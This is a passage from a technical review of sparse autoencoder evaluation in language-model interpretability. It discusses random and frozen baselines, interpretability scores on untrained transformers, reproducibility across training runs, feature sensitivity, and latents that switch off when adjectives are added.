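In the main results, the handicapped SAEs scored close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing measures how well the single best latent for a concept classifies texts. The editing test swaps some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes the country but not other facts, such as the language.

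However, these figures come from different handicapped versions, and no single version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The figures are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
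| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to trained SAEs on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen version also leaves room for directions to learn real features. A direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real feature at right angles to it, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions rarely exceed 0.06. Raising the minimum cosine similarity with the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves room for only 0.31 of a real feature. The editing score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, so much of the performance survived even when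 directions could move very little.

In both decoder versions, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Interpretability scores and probing depend on the firing pattern, not the dictionary direction, so good scores don't mean that random latents look meaningful. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

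The random dictionary's probing score of 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The test chooses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and among that many random latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. A good probing score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

The editing test has a similar problem on some models. One handicapped SAE for Llama-3-8B collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The test can hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one on that layer, so a small gap in scores there is little evidence of either SAE's quality.

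Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. But they also conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models, since handicapped TopK SAEs again score close to trained ones. That conclusion conflicts with their criticism, because if the tests can't detect whether an SAE has found real features, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

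### Labels for an untrained model

Even a fully trained SAE can produce readable latents from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights.

For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each and then tried to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for the largest model. Random versions of the smaller models scored lower, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found on one-layer models.

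A further control suggests that readable latents can come from the input rather than from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that the same word had a different vector every time, and scores fell to about chance. In the models with random weights, each word still has a fixed vector, and later layers transform it without necessarily destroying it. An SAE can learn a latent for "watermelon" there because the word leaves a consistent trace, and that latent describes the network correctly.

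In trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to more distinct tokens, whereas in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. A latent that fires on many different expressions of the same idea is therefore better evidence of something learned than a latent that fires on a single word, even if both have excellent descriptions.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something extra in trained models. An earlier study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depend on the whole position, so an SAE can recover less of them from the input alone.

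### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs and counted a pair of latents as shared if their encoder rows and their dictionary directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

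Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared 30%. This overlap is far more than chance, since the closest match between random dictionaries of the smaller size would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. But most latents in either SAE of a pair would still be missing from the other.

The unshared latents were often easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 at predicting where it fired. Its closest match in the other run fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. So a good description doesn't mean that another run would produce the same latent.

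Different training runs could produce different latents for two reasons. Each run may divide the activations in its own way, so that many latents correspond to nothing in particular in the model. Or the model may have far more features than the SAE has latents, and each run finds a different selection of them. After nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE were still unique to it. This share seemed to level off above zero as runs were added, which favours the first explanation, but nine runs are too few to be sure.

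The latents that fired most often tended to reappear in every other run, and the rarest in none, though there were many exceptions. This fits the results of Peng and colleagues and of Korznikov and colleagues, who found common features the easiest to recover. It also explains how 70% of a small SAE's latents can persist in larger SAEs while most latents in one large SAE have no match in another. The larger SAEs contain a stable core of latents and many additional ones for rarer patterns.

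ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. This favours the older design, but the L1 penalty also encourages absorption in every run, so the runs may agree on a wrong direction.

Agreement can also be low because training stopped too early. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement increased with longer training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited compute, the similarity between two dictionaries can stay within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries even when the reconstruction error seems to have settled.

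Penalising large weights can also increase agreement between runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added the sum of squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Because the dictionary directions had a fixed length, only the encoder rows could shrink. The share of surviving latents that matched across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

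With k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived training with the penalty, though the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same latents, but they didn't train one. Without the penalty, under 2% of latents were shared, far below the 42% on Pythia-160M, so the penalty may have been correcting a problem specific to this set-up.

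They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the model's activations pushed the text towards the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one, which is still low for latents with readable descriptions. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had valid descriptions, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one did, and the 13.0% covers only those 185. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%, which is not clearly different from 6.3%.

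### What a zero records

Most interpretability scores can't detect a latent that misses half its concept. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads a latent's description and sorts 50 sequences that activate the latent from 50 random ones that don't. If a concept appears in one sequence in 1,000 and the latent misses half of those sequences, a missed case appears among the 50 random sequences in only about one test in 40, so the latent scores almost as well as a perfect detector.

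Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) designed a test for these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten more of the same kind, and measured how many of the new texts activated the latent. The test doesn't use a written description, so a vague or mistaken label can't cause a failure.

They applied it to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair, human judges compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

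So about 6% of these readable latents miss at least half of the cases that look just like their own examples. The true share is probably higher. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of latents at this width. Most of the examples they gave the language model were also those that activated the latent most strongly, and a latent is more likely to miss weak or unusual cases. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, as we would expect if specific latents absorb cases from general ones.

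A small change in context can also set a latent to zero. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on the word "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the original latents to stay on and some new ones to turn on. In a toy model with known features, wide enough SAEs behaved this way.

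In language models, adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents, in a test of 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. More latents switched off as the number of adjectives grew. Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

Some losses are correct. For example, a latent for "a noun that directly follows an article" should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. The comparison also ignores activation strength, so it treats a drop to zero from a barely positive value the same as one from a very high value.

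The pre-activations are more informative than the zeros. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer in the same sentence. Of the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% had pre-activations near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the evidence for these latents had faded and that they were not being actively suppressed.

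Some of these zeros must be narrow misses, but we can't tell how many. For JumpReLU, "near zero" means a pre-activation anywhere between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's threshold. That range includes latents just below θ, which almost fired, as well as latents near −θ, which were about 2θ short of firing. The SAE outputs exactly 0 for both.

The rate of narrow misses depends on the feature's strength. In the earlier example, the latent has a threshold of 0.4 and the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1. The latent almost never misses its feature at strength 1, but it misses 16% of cases at strength 0.5 and half of them at strength 0.4. Anyone who needs to know whether a feature is absent should therefore look at the pre-activation as well as the code.
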